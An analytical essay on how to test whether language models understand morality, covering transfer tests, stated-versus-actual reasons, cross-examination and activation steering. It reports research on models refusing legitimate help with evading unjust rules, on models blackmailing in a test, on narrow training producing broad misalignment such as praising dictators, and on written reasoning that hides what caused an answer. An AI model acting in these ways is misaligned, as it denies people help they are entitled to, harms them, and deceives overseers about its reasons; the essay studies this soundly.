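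Other studies have found that people's moral judgments shift with the order of the cases. Nobody has given people Wasson and colleagues' vignettes in both orders and analysed each set separately, so it is unclear how often a person who understands morality would pass. The 0.98 in the earlier invented transitivity test is probably too high for a test this strict, so the models' failures are weaker evidence that they lack moral understanding.

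Passing is also weak evidence of moral understanding, as with other consistency checks. A program that always judged the alphabetically later vignette to be worse would meet all three standards perfectly. Wasson and colleagues accept this and cite research finding that fruit flies choose mates transitively.

All five models tested had to answer without reasoning, because the method depends on the first token. Testers could let models reason by asking each question many times and counting the answers. A proponent should predict that the rankings will then mostly stay the same when the order of the acts changes, and that any remaining changes will involve acts that are about equally wrong. A skeptic who thinks models rely on surface wording should predict that the order will still decide many verdicts, and that the model will write a fluent case for whichever act it favours. A skeptic who thinks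 models simulate a thoughtful person should expect much the same improvement as the proponent. Continued reversals between clearly unequal acts, such as running over a squirrel and holding a bake sale, would count against both the proponent and this second skeptic.

On the graded statements, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6%, and that of its smallest version from 25.3% to 58.2%. It added about four points for Opus 4.6 and two for Nemotron 3 Super, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Reasoning evidently doesn't make every model more coherent, but most of these ladders concern politics and money, so they are a poor guide to how reasoning would affect a ranking of wrongs.

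## Carrying a principle into an unfamiliar domain

A model that ranks familiar wrongs consistently may still be unable to judge unfamiliar ones. Hills's list of abilities includes drawing the right conclusion from similar reasons in a new case. Transfer is a demanding version of this ability, in which a principle from one domain is applied in another that has the same moral structure but a different vocabulary. Someone who understands why a surgeon needs a patient's agreement should see what is wrong with secretly filming a lodger, although descriptions of the two cases would share few words. Unseen dilemmas also test new cases, but a transfer test specifies in advance which principle the model should apply.

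### How to build a transfer test

Suppose the principle is that a doctor may treat a patient only if the patient knows the main drawbacks, can refuse without penalty and has not had a change of mind. The tester teaches it with hospital cases, either in the prompt or by further training, and then describes an invented society called Tesk. Everyone in Tesk hears a private tune on falling asleep. If a piper plays someone's tune at the harvest, the whole village sleeps well for a year, but the owner never hears the tune again. Going by the principle, the model has to say whether the piper did wrong in each of these cases:

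- Ilo knew that she would lose her tune and was free to refuse, and she said yes.
- Ilo said yes, but the piper hadn't mentioned that she would lose it.
- Ilo knew and said yes, but villagers who refuse may not use the well.
- Ilo said yes in spring and shook her head on the day, and the piper played anyway.

The principle permits only the first performance. Nothing in the story mentions consent, doctors or treatment, so matching words won't get a model far.

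But chatbots are trained on a great deal of text about consent, so a correct answer may not come from the lesson. The tester therefore teaches a second copy of the model a control principle set in the same hospital, that a doctor should do whatever benefits people most overall. This principle permits all four performances, since one tune helps a whole village sleep well. If both copies condemn the same three pipers, they are relying on what they learned before the lesson.

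The gap between the two copies measures the effect of the lesson. In the hospital, the copy taught about consent might condemn 95% of the acts that violate the consent principle and the other copy 15%, a gap of 80 points. If they condemn 75% and 25% of the matching acts in Tesk, the gap shrinks by 30 points, to 50. The tester also gives people the same lessons and cases. If their gap shrinks by 25 points, from 70 to 45, the model carries the principle over nearly as well as they do.

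In a similar test, researchers at Anthropic trained copies of a model on identical examples of preferences about cheese, along with documents that attributed the preferences to different values. Each copy then favoured the value from its own documents in political opinions and in choices about things like literature, transport and art. The examples were the same, so the difference must have come from the stated reasons. Anthropic calls this a toy demonstration, and the training examples showed a taste in cheese rather than a moral principle.

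### What a drop can mean

A proponent should expect the gap to shrink about as much for a strong model as for people. A skeptic who thinks models recall answers should expect it to nearly vanish, because nobody has written about Tesk. One who thinks models rely on surface wording should expect it to shrink as familiar words disappear, and to grow again if the tester adds a signed form, even one Ilo couldn't read. One who thinks models simulate a thoughtful person should expect the same modest drop as the proponent, so a small drop is evidence against recall and reliance on wording but hardly any against simulation.

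A large drop is harder to interpret. The model may have misunderstood Tesk, perhaps by assuming that Ilo gets her tune back after a year, or the format of the questions may have confused it. To separate these problems from a failure of transfer, the tester can state the principle in Tesk's own terms, so that the model has nothing to carry over: a piper may play a tune only if its owner knows she will lose it, can refuse without penalty and has not changed her mind. Suppose the model gets 70% of the Tesk cases right after the hospital lesson. If it gets 95% with the local rule, the missing 25 points reflect a failure of transfer. If it gets only 72%, most of its errors have another cause, and the tester can check whether it understands the facts with simple questions such as "Will Ilo hear her tune next winter?"

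*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* shows a misleading drop of this sort in probes of models' internal activity. When the researchers moved the probes to dilemmas, those for care and fairness still worked, but those for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. The patterns that marked authority and loyalty were still there, but the probes needed a different cut-off score to detect them.

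A model may also be bad at extending rules in general, not just moral ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes tests in which ten models had to extend rules in arithmetic and geometry, and concludes that they had not really mastered the skill. A transfer test should therefore include, for comparison, a non-moral rule of similar complexity, such as one for when a piper has to replace a reed.

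Shared vocabulary causes the opposite error and makes transfer look better than it is. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) describes classifiers that had to tell whether a question framed a moral case in terms of rules or consequences. Two that used only word patterns were perfect on the original questions but fell to chance when the researchers rewrote them without the stock phrases. A probe of the model's internal activity scored 59% on the rewritten questions, a little better than chance, but a simple search for hand-picked keywords scored 75%.

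### From an abstract value to a concrete case

Most existing studies test weaker forms of transfer, without a control principle. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about which values matter in moral judgment generally, and vignettes about concrete violations of those values. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, each model was about as consistent as people within the questionnaire and within the vignettes, but its questionnaire answers hardly predicted its judgments of the vignettes. R², the share of variation in one set of scores explained by the other, was 0.01 to 0.10 for the models and 0.17 to 0.38 for people. MINT Research concludes that models "cannot transfer principles across contexts".

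This conclusion is too strong. People's scores vary because people have different values, whereas Nunes and colleagues sampled the same model repeatedly, so its scores varied mostly by chance. A model that rated care as very important every time and condemned cruelty every time would be perfectly consistent, but its R² would be close to zero because its scores would have no real variation to predict.

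A higher R² wouldn't show that a model can apply a principle either. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, point out that people who care equally about harm can apply different principles. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, whatever the total. They would disagree about Ilo's tune, and a questionnaire about how much they care about harm would not reveal their disagreement.

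*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with ten newer models and 47 people. Participants answered a questionnaire on ten values, such as security and benevolence, and then chose between courses of action in dilemmas from Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. The correlation between declared values and choices averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people, but with only ten values to correlate, this difference is too small to mean much. Reasoning does not seem to remove the gap between models' stated values and their behaviour. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the dialogue models wrote for 4,941 scenarios diverged from their stated values even when they reasoned explicitly first.

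In a more direct test of transfer, Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models which option best expressed it. The models averaged 88.7%, close to the 91.3% that two experts averaged on a sample of 50 questions. Models can evidently match an abstract value to a concrete action, even if their own choices don't follow the values they declare. However, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the options, and the four models tested included GPT and Qwen models, so some of the matches may have been easier because the options reflected how those model families express each value.

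### From a principle to an argument

The RIET Lab's benchmark, by Kierans and colleagues, tests whether models can reconstruct moral arguments, and so examines the steps between a principle and a conclusion. The researchers took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Models had to find the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. In one example, the first premise is that if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees pleasure but cuts you off from reality. The second premise is that refusing it is not irrational. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

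An LLM judge compared the answers with a reference list. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are on the list) and recall (the share of the list that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. A model that found the one correct conclusion but also listed three wrong ones would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.4. The low scores are therefore compatible with finding the right answer most of the time, and the models' written reasoning showed that over-listing was common.

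The follow-up experiments support this explanation. Telling models how many premises to find raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.510 to 0.662. A short explanation of what counts as a conclusion raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 0.552 to 0.663 in one version of the task. When the researchers gave five models the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 still scored well above the others at finding conclusions, at 0.73 compared with 0.44 to 0.52. The judge agreed only moderately with a human marker, and nobody has tested people, so it is unclear how good any of these scores is.

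Kierans and colleagues accept that reconstructing an argument doesn't show that a model can apply a theory to a new case. The models also seemed to be familiar with these arguments already. A transfer test could keep the form of the pleasure machine argument but change the subject to fishing. If having fish were all that mattered to anglers, turning down a free bucket of fish from the market would be irrational. It isn't irrational, so something else matters to anglers too. A model that has only memorised the debate about the pleasure machine should do much worse on the fishing version than on the original.

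### From a rule to a justified exception

Applying a rule well sometimes means recognising when to break it. A person who understands why people queue will let someone go to the front to hand in a lost purse. MINT Research reports that Jin and colleagues (2022) found that earlier models relied heavily on the literal rule and on individual words, with a correlation of 0.902 for certain keywords. A later system that combined GPT-4 with features drawn from moral psychology had an F1 score of 84.34 out of 100 on the same test, about 20 points above the previous best. We can learn little about GPT-4 alone from that improvement, because part of the answer came from psychologists' theories.

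Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested how current models handle exceptions to rules. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests for help evading a rule. In most cases the rule was illegitimate, unjust or unfairly applied, or the person had a good reason for an exception. In the control cases the rule deserved compliance. The requests read like ordinary pleas for help and avoided words such as "unjust", so a model had to work out what was wrong with the rule. An LLM judge recorded whether each of 18 model configurations gave usable help, and two human reviewers agreed almost perfectly with these judgments.

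The models helped with 24.6% of the requests to evade a bad rule and 4.2% of the requests to evade a good one. They responded to the difference, but still failed to help in three-quarters of the cases where Pattison and colleagues thought they should. An automated check flagged 57.4% of the bad-rule cases because helping would require dangerous knowledge, so some of those refusals may have been sensible. Lazar has since described the cases as posing no prospect of harm, which doesn't fit that figure. In the remaining cases the models refused 59.6% of the time, and the gap between bad and good rules widened to 33 points.

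Grok 4 helped most often, with 58.0% of requests to evade bad rules and 33.5% of requests to evade good ones. Pattison and colleagues call it more permissive rather than more discriminating. Its gap of 24.5 points is slightly above average, but it helps people evade good rules too often.

The judge also found that models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, and in more than half of the ones they refused. The human reviewers thought the judge was too generous on this point, so the true figure is probably lower. Lazar attributes the refusals to post-training rather than a lack of ability. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) cites supporting research in which models formed a broad grasp of morality during pretraining, but used only a small part of it when deciding whether to refuse, a behavior they learned in later training.

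If Lazar is right, a refusal is weak evidence about moral understanding, since an employee may think a company rule is absurd and still decline to help a customer get around it. Testers could learn more by also asking the model, without requesting help, whether it would be wrong for the person to break the rule. A model that understands the exception should answer that it would not be wrong, while one that matches words about rule-breaking to disapproval should condemn the person as well as refusing to help.

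### From text to video

A model may also have to apply a principle in a different medium. A written vignette states the morally relevant facts, whereas a video of a busy kitchen shows a worker's burned hand along with pans, steam and a radio. EgoNormia tests models on frames from first-person videos, using multiple-choice questions about which action the norms of the situation support, and reports poor results. Lazar objects that such questions assume one right answer, and says he and his colleagues found many of the items ambiguous.

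Lazar's group built its own test, NoRa, from 190 video clips. People annotated each clip with the morally relevant facts, the reasons those facts give, an argument and a sensible course of action. The researchers assess whether a model's analysis is coherent and fits what happened in the clip. NoRa has no human baseline, and Lazar says it doesn't support definitive claims about models' visual moral reasoning.

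As Lazar describes them, neither test separates a model's moral failures from its failures to perceive what is in a video. A tester could separate the two by also giving the model an accurate written description of each clip that includes the pans and the radio. If the model ignores the burned hand in the video but responds to it in the description, it probably has trouble with video. If it overlooks the hand in both, it has trouble picking out what matters. Showing people the same clips would show how much to expect a model to notice.

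### From a narrow lesson to broad conduct

Further training can teach a lesson in one domain without stating any principle. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code and found that they misbehaved on subjects unrelated to coding. According to the summary of these results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), models praised dictators and recommended crimes after 6,000 examples. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the training presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. This control resembles teaching a second principle, because the examples stayed nearly identical and only the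 apparent reason for them changed.

The spread could mean that the model has a general concept of wrongdoing and learned to favour it, or that the model adopted a different persona, one that would write bad code on purpose. Most of the evidence favours a change of persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity, a "toxic persona", that researchers can use to increase or decrease the misconduct. A little further training on harmless data reversed the change, even when the data had nothing to do with ethics. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traces such patterns to web text about villains and domination. Training on that text did not reliably cause misconduct, but training on question-and-answer pairs made from it did.

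Nadaf went further and blocked a set of persona-related patterns throughout training, which cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, which makes that result less impressive. Adding the patterns to an untouched model produced misconduct in up to 45.4% of answers. In Nadaf's runs on insecure code, the judged answers also failed to reproduce the contrast with the security-course version, which caused at least as much misconduct. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) report in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that some narrowly trained models behave harmfully while describing themselves as aligned, which doesn't fit a simple switch to a persona that knows it is villainous.

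A change of persona still requires some general grasp of what bad conduct is. Writing insecure code, recommending crimes and praising dictators share no vocabulary, so a character who does all three is consistent only if something else connects them. The spread across these behaviors is therefore evidence against recall and reliance on surface wording, but not against simulation, since skeptics who favor that explanation already say that models play characters.

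Safety training in one area can also improve behavior in others. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model, built on Mistral 7B, that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained copies on 500 general helpfulness examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. On a broad safety test, even the worst copy's rate of harmful answers was about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's, and the improvement extended to categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

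The design also came close to using a control principle. Four written constitutions guided the training answers, based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. After training, the consequentialist copies agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and the deontological copies did the opposite. If the training had only produced a generic good assistant, the copies should have had similar moral outlooks. The virtue-ethics result is less informative because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics, and the subordinate copies gave mixed results. The study measured these outlooks by asking whether a model would say certain sentences, such as one about always following moral rules, so a copy may have learned how a utilitarian talks without learning to apply the principle.

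Teaching a model the reasons for good behavior seems to help it behave well in new situations. Researchers at Anthropic found that training a model on dilemmas similar to those in one test reduced misconduct on that test but not on separate measures, while training it on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved its conduct more generally. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good answers cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 22% to 15%, and that including ethical deliberation in the answers cut it to 3%. A small set of examples in which the AI advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well as a set 28 times larger that imitated the test. This is a real form of transfer, because the model learned from advising others and then behaved better itself. Still, the success of the stories suggests that the persona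 a model adopts plays a part, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic blames the original misconduct mainly on internet text that portrays AI as evil.

To test whether a model has learned a principle or only a persona, researchers could give Del Pinal and colleagues' copies cases where the theories conflict and the familiar words don't appear. The consequentialist copy should excuse the piper who didn't tell Ilo that she would lose her tune, and the deontological copy should condemn him. If both condemn him equally often while still endorsing their own theory's slogans, they have learned to talk like their theories without applying them. Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023 and might not follow the story, so researchers would also have to test the copies with each rule stated in Tesk's own terms before concluding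 that they failed to transfer it.

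## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A model can give a good justification that played no part in its choice. Suppose a housing officer asks a model which of two people should get the only empty flat. Mrs Okafor's home has black mould that has put her son in hospital, and Mr Lind sleeps in his car. The model picks Mrs Okafor, giving her son's health as the reason. When the officer lists the two in the opposite order, it picks Mr Lind, giving his lack of any home as the reason. Both justifications are sensible, so someone who saw only one of the answers could not tell that the model chose whoever was listed first.

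Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not show what caused the answer. Kasat and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which written reasoning misrepresented the causes of models' answers, and later work that found the same problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tests whether written reasoning matters by comparing five models with and without it on 100 scenarios. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and changed the ethical theory that the model named as its basis in 9% to 19%. Reasoning therefore seems mostly to relabel decisions that the model would have made anyway, though much of the relabelling may be noise. When the researcher sent identical requests three times, the named theory varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios.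 Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, which is too little to change many verdicts.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use a better method called resampling. They keep a model's reasoning up to some point, have the model write the rest many times, and compare the answers. They found that a hint in the prompt could influence the answer without the reasoning mentioning it. The influence built up gradually and persisted when they removed the hint partway through. Sentences they inserted by hand had small and unstable effects. A tester who inserts "Mr Lind has no home" into the reasoning and sees no change in the answer therefore shouldn't conclude that the model ignores homelessness. A better test would compare many continuations in which the model raised the point itself with many in which it didn't.

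### Comparing reasons with actions

Kasat and colleagues looked for a mismatch between what models choose and how they justify it. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages. Kohlberg's best-known dilemma is about Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and considers stealing it. The table gives an invented argument for each stage, with the shares of adults and of model responses that Kasat and colleagues report:

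| Stage | What matters | Argument about Heinz | Adults | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he'll go to prison | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | Self-interest | He should, because he needs his wife | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | He should, because a good husband would | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | Law and order | He shouldn't, because society depends on people obeying the law | 50% | 10% |
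| 5 | The principles behind laws | He should, because laws exist to protect people | 15% | 55% |
| 6 | Universal principles | He should, because any life matters more than property | 5% | 31% |

Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas with three kinds of prompt, and other language models sorted the more than 600 responses into stages. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, had an average stage of 5.17. Overall, the stage of a model's argument matched its choice fairly well, scoring 0.61 on a correlation-like measure from 0 to 1. But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave stage 5 or 6 arguments for choices more typical of stages 3 and 4. The researchers call this "moral decoupling". It was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, which their developers had trained to reason.

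Decoupling between a model's stated reasons and its choice would be good evidence that the reasons didn't produce the choice, but comparing their Kohlberg stages is a doubtful way to measure it. In Kohlberg's theory, a stage describes an argument, and people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug, so there is no obvious way to assign a stage to the choice itself. A more convincing mismatch would be a model that argues that life matters more than property and then tells Heinz not to steal. The absence of a mismatch would be weak evidence of understanding, because a model can choose first and then write a reason that fits.

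Kasat and colleagues also find it suspicious that each model stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas. They argue that a system whose output doesn't depend on the problem isn't reasoning about it. But a constant stage means only that the type of argument stayed the same. A judge who always argues from principle would get the same stage in every case and could still think carefully about each one.

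They also acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what developers reward in training, so the scale may measure only a way of talking. As a partial check, they report that Qwen3-30B Coder, which had less training in moral talk, scored lower. But in their own figures, its average stage is 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and Qwen3-32B's 5.00.

The lack of progress through the stages is also weak evidence, since a machine needn't learn as a child does. The researchers compared finished models of different sizes rather than following one model as it learned. They could follow one model by scoring copies saved at different points in its training.

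### Pairs where the impressive reason is the wrong one

Kasat and colleagues propose a better experiment, using pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding response conflicts with the right action. They predict "systematic divergence" between justification and action in models that have only learned moral rhetoric, but not in models whose reasons guide their actions.

For example, a pair might involve Walter, who is 84, clear-headed and living in a care home. In one version he refuses his Tuesday bath, although the home's rules require one. In the other he wants to prop open the fire door next to his room because he likes the breeze. Talk of dignity and autonomy supports letting him do what he wants in both versions. That is the right verdict on the bath, but the fire door should stay shut because smoke could reach thirty sleeping neighbours.

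A model might respond to the fire door in several ways:

- It keeps the door shut because of the neighbours.
- It praises Walter's autonomy and props the door open.
- It praises Walter's autonomy and keeps the door shut anyway.

The action diverges from the reason only in the last response. A model that props the door open makes a bad decision that follows from its reason, so it would pass a test that checked only for divergence. The tester therefore has to judge both the action and whether it fits the reason.

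The prediction is useful because it can fail, though it would be more useful with an estimate of how much divergence to expect. It applies only to skeptics who think models repeat impressive phrases. Skeptics who think models simulate a thoughtful person should expect the models to keep the door shut and mention the neighbours, as a proponent would. People would have to take the test too, since they also make decisions on instinct and then find respectable reasons for them.

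### Cross-examining the model

A tester can also question a model about its reasons. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of argument, called argument schemes. Each has critical questions about the points where that kind of argument tends to be weak.

Suppose Mei tells Dora in confidence that she owes £40,000 from gambling. Mei is engaged to Dora's brother, who is about to buy a house with her. A model advises Dora to tell him, because otherwise he will share a mortgage with someone who may not be able to pay. This is an argument from consequences, and a tester could ask these critical questions about it:

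- How likely is it that Mei won't be able to pay?
- What evidence is there for that?
- What harm might come from telling him?

An argument about how to achieve a goal also raises the question of whether there is a better way. For example, Dora could give Mei a week to tell the brother herself. A model that had merely matched hidden debts to honesty might answer all of these questions by repeating that couples shouldn't keep secrets. A model that understood its own argument would see that waiting a week wouldn't hurt the brother if he hasn't signed yet, and would probably change its advice.

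Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tried this on nine models with 200 dilemmas chosen because the right answer was unclear. For each dilemma:

1. The model reasoned, gave a verdict and justified it.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argument scheme in the reasoning and, separately, in the justification. It then rewrote that scheme's critical questions to fit the case.
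3. The model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. People settled the cases where the two judges disagreed about whether a defence had failed.

Average scores ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the scored defences, 18.2% failed at least one criterion, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for two-thirds of these failures. Some of Llama's failures came from trouble with the answer format. Only 2.1% of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Weak defences mostly hedged, using more words like "might" and "perhaps". Hedging is an odd thing to penalise in dilemmas selected for being unclear, and the researchers accept that their scoring can't tell a fair concession from an evasive one.

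Most relevant to our question, the reasoning and the justification used different schemes in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so a model may decide by weighing values and then justify its decision by outcomes. Some of these differences may come from the labelling, though, since a single model chose the labels and several of the schemes are similar. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers also had only the providers' summaries of the reasoning.

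Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for this test set, the results disconfirm the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, which holds that a process that matches surface patterns breaks down when someone challenges the steps of its argument. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rules out only crude imitation, because training text is full of people answering objections and a good simulator would have learned to do the same. The researchers also point out that models that could defend their verdicts failed the coherence conditions in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, an earlier study by the same three people.

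As a control for cross-examination, the tester could assign the model the verdict it rejected and have it defend that one under the same questioning. If it did equally well, its skill at defending a verdict would be almost no evidence of how it reached one. Lazar thinks models can easily produce justifications for any side, so we should probably expect this result.

The tester can also use the critical questions to choose which facts to change. If the model says that Dora should speak up because of the mortgage, the tester can rewrite the story so that the brother isn't buying anything and Mei has repaid what she owed. If the model still tells Dora to speak up, now citing honesty, it probably wasn't relying on the mortgage. But it may have had two reasons that were each sufficient, so the tester should also try removing both.

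### Reading and changing internal activity

Asking a model about its reasons produces more text from the same model. Researchers can instead examine the numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. Probes can often read a feature, such as whether a story involves betrayal, from these numbers. But the numbers also contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the model's verdict. For example, a probe could probably detect that Mei's debts are in pounds, but no one thinks the currency affects the advice.

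To show that a feature plays a causal role, researchers have to change it and see whether the verdict changes. In steering, they add a vector to the activity at some layer of the model:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Researchers can push a model's internal activity *h* toward a feature by replacing it with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction associated with the feature and α sets how strongly to push. They often find *v* by averaging the activity over stories with the feature and subtracting the average over stories without it. If the push changes the verdict, the feature can influence it. To find out whether the model normally relies on the feature, they have to remove it and see whether the verdict gets worse.

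*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* steered 14 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, towards or away from care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. This overstates how easily steering works, because the researchers used the layer where each model responded best. The categories were also detectable in models trained only to predict text, though in the weakest cases the measure ranked a post about the moral category above one about ordinary social norms little more than 55% of the time.

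The researchers argue from this that models do more than mimic moral language. They have shown that models' internal moral categories affect their answers, but a good simulator of moral writing would need those categories too. Steering also shifted the models' political answers as one would expect in people, with loyalty, authority and sanctity going together with conservatism. Steering may therefore have made the models answer more like a certain kind of person, without giving them a reason to judge any particular act differently.

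*Rule vs. Consequence* reports large effects in small models. It finds one direction for whether a question asks about a rule or about outcomes, and another for whether the answer is permissive. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the first changed the odds of "acceptable" by a factor of about 7.6 on one group of 60 questions. The average shift was about as large as its standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 1.03). But two random directions had more than a third as much effect in a comparable test, and steering raised the model's overall accuracy only from 61.3% to 65.0%.

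Removing the direction had almost no effect, so the model doesn't seem to need it. Its strength was also unrelated to whether the model reasoned from rules or outcomes on neutral questions. It seems to track how someone posed the question rather than how the model decides. The study also includes ten pairs of questions, each pair about one scenario where the rule and the outcome call for opposite answers. Steering corrected three of the ten answers about rules and changed none of those about outcomes, but we can't conclude much from ten pairs.

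*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* provides the most careful evidence about what causes a model's verdict. It studies attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier words in the prompt. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differed by about a word, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. They copied a head's output while the model processed one phrase into its run on the other, and measured how much the verdict changed. This identified ten influential heads in each of 14 models.

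Removing those heads took away a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better version. On 400 scenarios from an established ethics benchmark, it took away 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. So the models rely on these heads for moral verdicts, but they rely on them just as much when judging whether something is rude, imprudent, ugly or badly argued. The individual features that seemed moral mostly detected the word "morally".

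The models also identified which standard a phrase was about, matching human annotators' choices 81% to 92% of the time. This ability had little effect on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction for moral content weakened the preference in moral cases by only 2% to 11%.

The finding shows that driving moral verdicts isn't enough for a component to count as moral understanding. I don't think it shows that models have no real moral sense, because psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have separate mechanisms for morality or apply a general capacity for judging conduct.

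Emotion raises a similar problem. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Anthropic reported finding 171 representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what it writes. The paper accepts this influence but finds that the representations don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested the outputs of seven models and found that adding pride or fear to the same situation moved their moral ratings in opposite directions, with larger shifts in smaller models. If a representation of fear made a model condemn an act that had frightened nobody, it would have caused the verdict without being a good reason for it.

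Most of this work uses open models far smaller than the strongest current systems and examines verdicts of a word or a number instead of extended reasoning. A strong push can also put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, and a model may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes nothing. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models but can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on the morally relevant considerations.

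### Telling a moral reason from a learned opinion

Suppose researchers found a feature that reliably drove a model's verdicts on theft. It might represent the owner's lack of consent, or it might represent people's disapproval of theft. Steering it would change the verdict in either case. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes requiring that ethically relevant features cause the conclusion across controlled changes of framing, which would help distinguish the two. It also calls for matched non-moral controls and for people to check what the features represent. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) takes a step towards such tests by using steering to control how strongly a model's judgment depends on contextual details, such as whether hostages are the decider's own family.

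A more decisive experiment could use Tom, who opened his flatmate Ana's post. In one version she had asked him to open it, and in the other she had asked him to leave it. The researchers would find where the model represents her request and copy that part of its activity from one version into the other, leaving the text alone. If the model responds to moral reasons, several things should happen:

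- Its verdict on Tom should flip.
- Its explanation should change too, and cite the request that the researchers copied in.
- The same kind of swap should make no difference where Ana's wishes are irrelevant, such as whether Tom may run a red light on the way to the airport.
- Changing the model's representation of what the neighbours think of Tom should change its prediction of their opinion and leave its own verdict alone.

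If the verdict flipped but the explanation still cited the old request, whatever decided the verdict would not have produced the explanation. If the verdict followed the neighbours, the model would be tracking opinion. A skeptic who thinks models simulate people should say in advance which of these results to expect, because a model simulating typical people might well follow the neighbours, but one simulating a thoughtful person should not.

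A model that did all four would be judging Tom because of what Ana asked, which is competence in May's sense, at least for this one consideration. The model may have picked up from human writing the opinion that Tom should do what Ana asked, but Tom presumably picked it up from his parents, and we don't usually take that to mean he lacks moral understanding.

None of these studies includes this experiment. The hardest part would be finding the representation of Ana's request, which has to encode who wanted what, not just the presence of a word like "asked".

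## Predicting what people will later judge right or wrong

A model that only tracks moral opinion can report what people think now, but it has no obvious way of predicting what they will think in thirty years. If opinion tends to move towards the side with better reasons, a model that grasps moral reasons might work out where opinion is heading while most of the text it learned from still takes the other side.

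Researchers could train a model only on text from before a certain date, ask it which accepted practices people will later condemn, and check its answers against what happened. They could also have a current model forecast the results of future surveys and check the forecasts once the surveys are done.

If the historical test asked only about practices that people later came to condemn, such as caning schoolchildren, a model trained on text up to 1913 could get every answer right by always predicting condemnation. The test therefore also has to include practices that people still accept, such as keeping dogs, and some that people condemned in 1913 and accept now, such as women wearing trousers. The result also depends on when the predictions are checked. A prediction, based on text up to 1913, that Americans would turn against alcohol would have seemed right in 1920, when Prohibition began,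 but much less so in 1933, when it ended.

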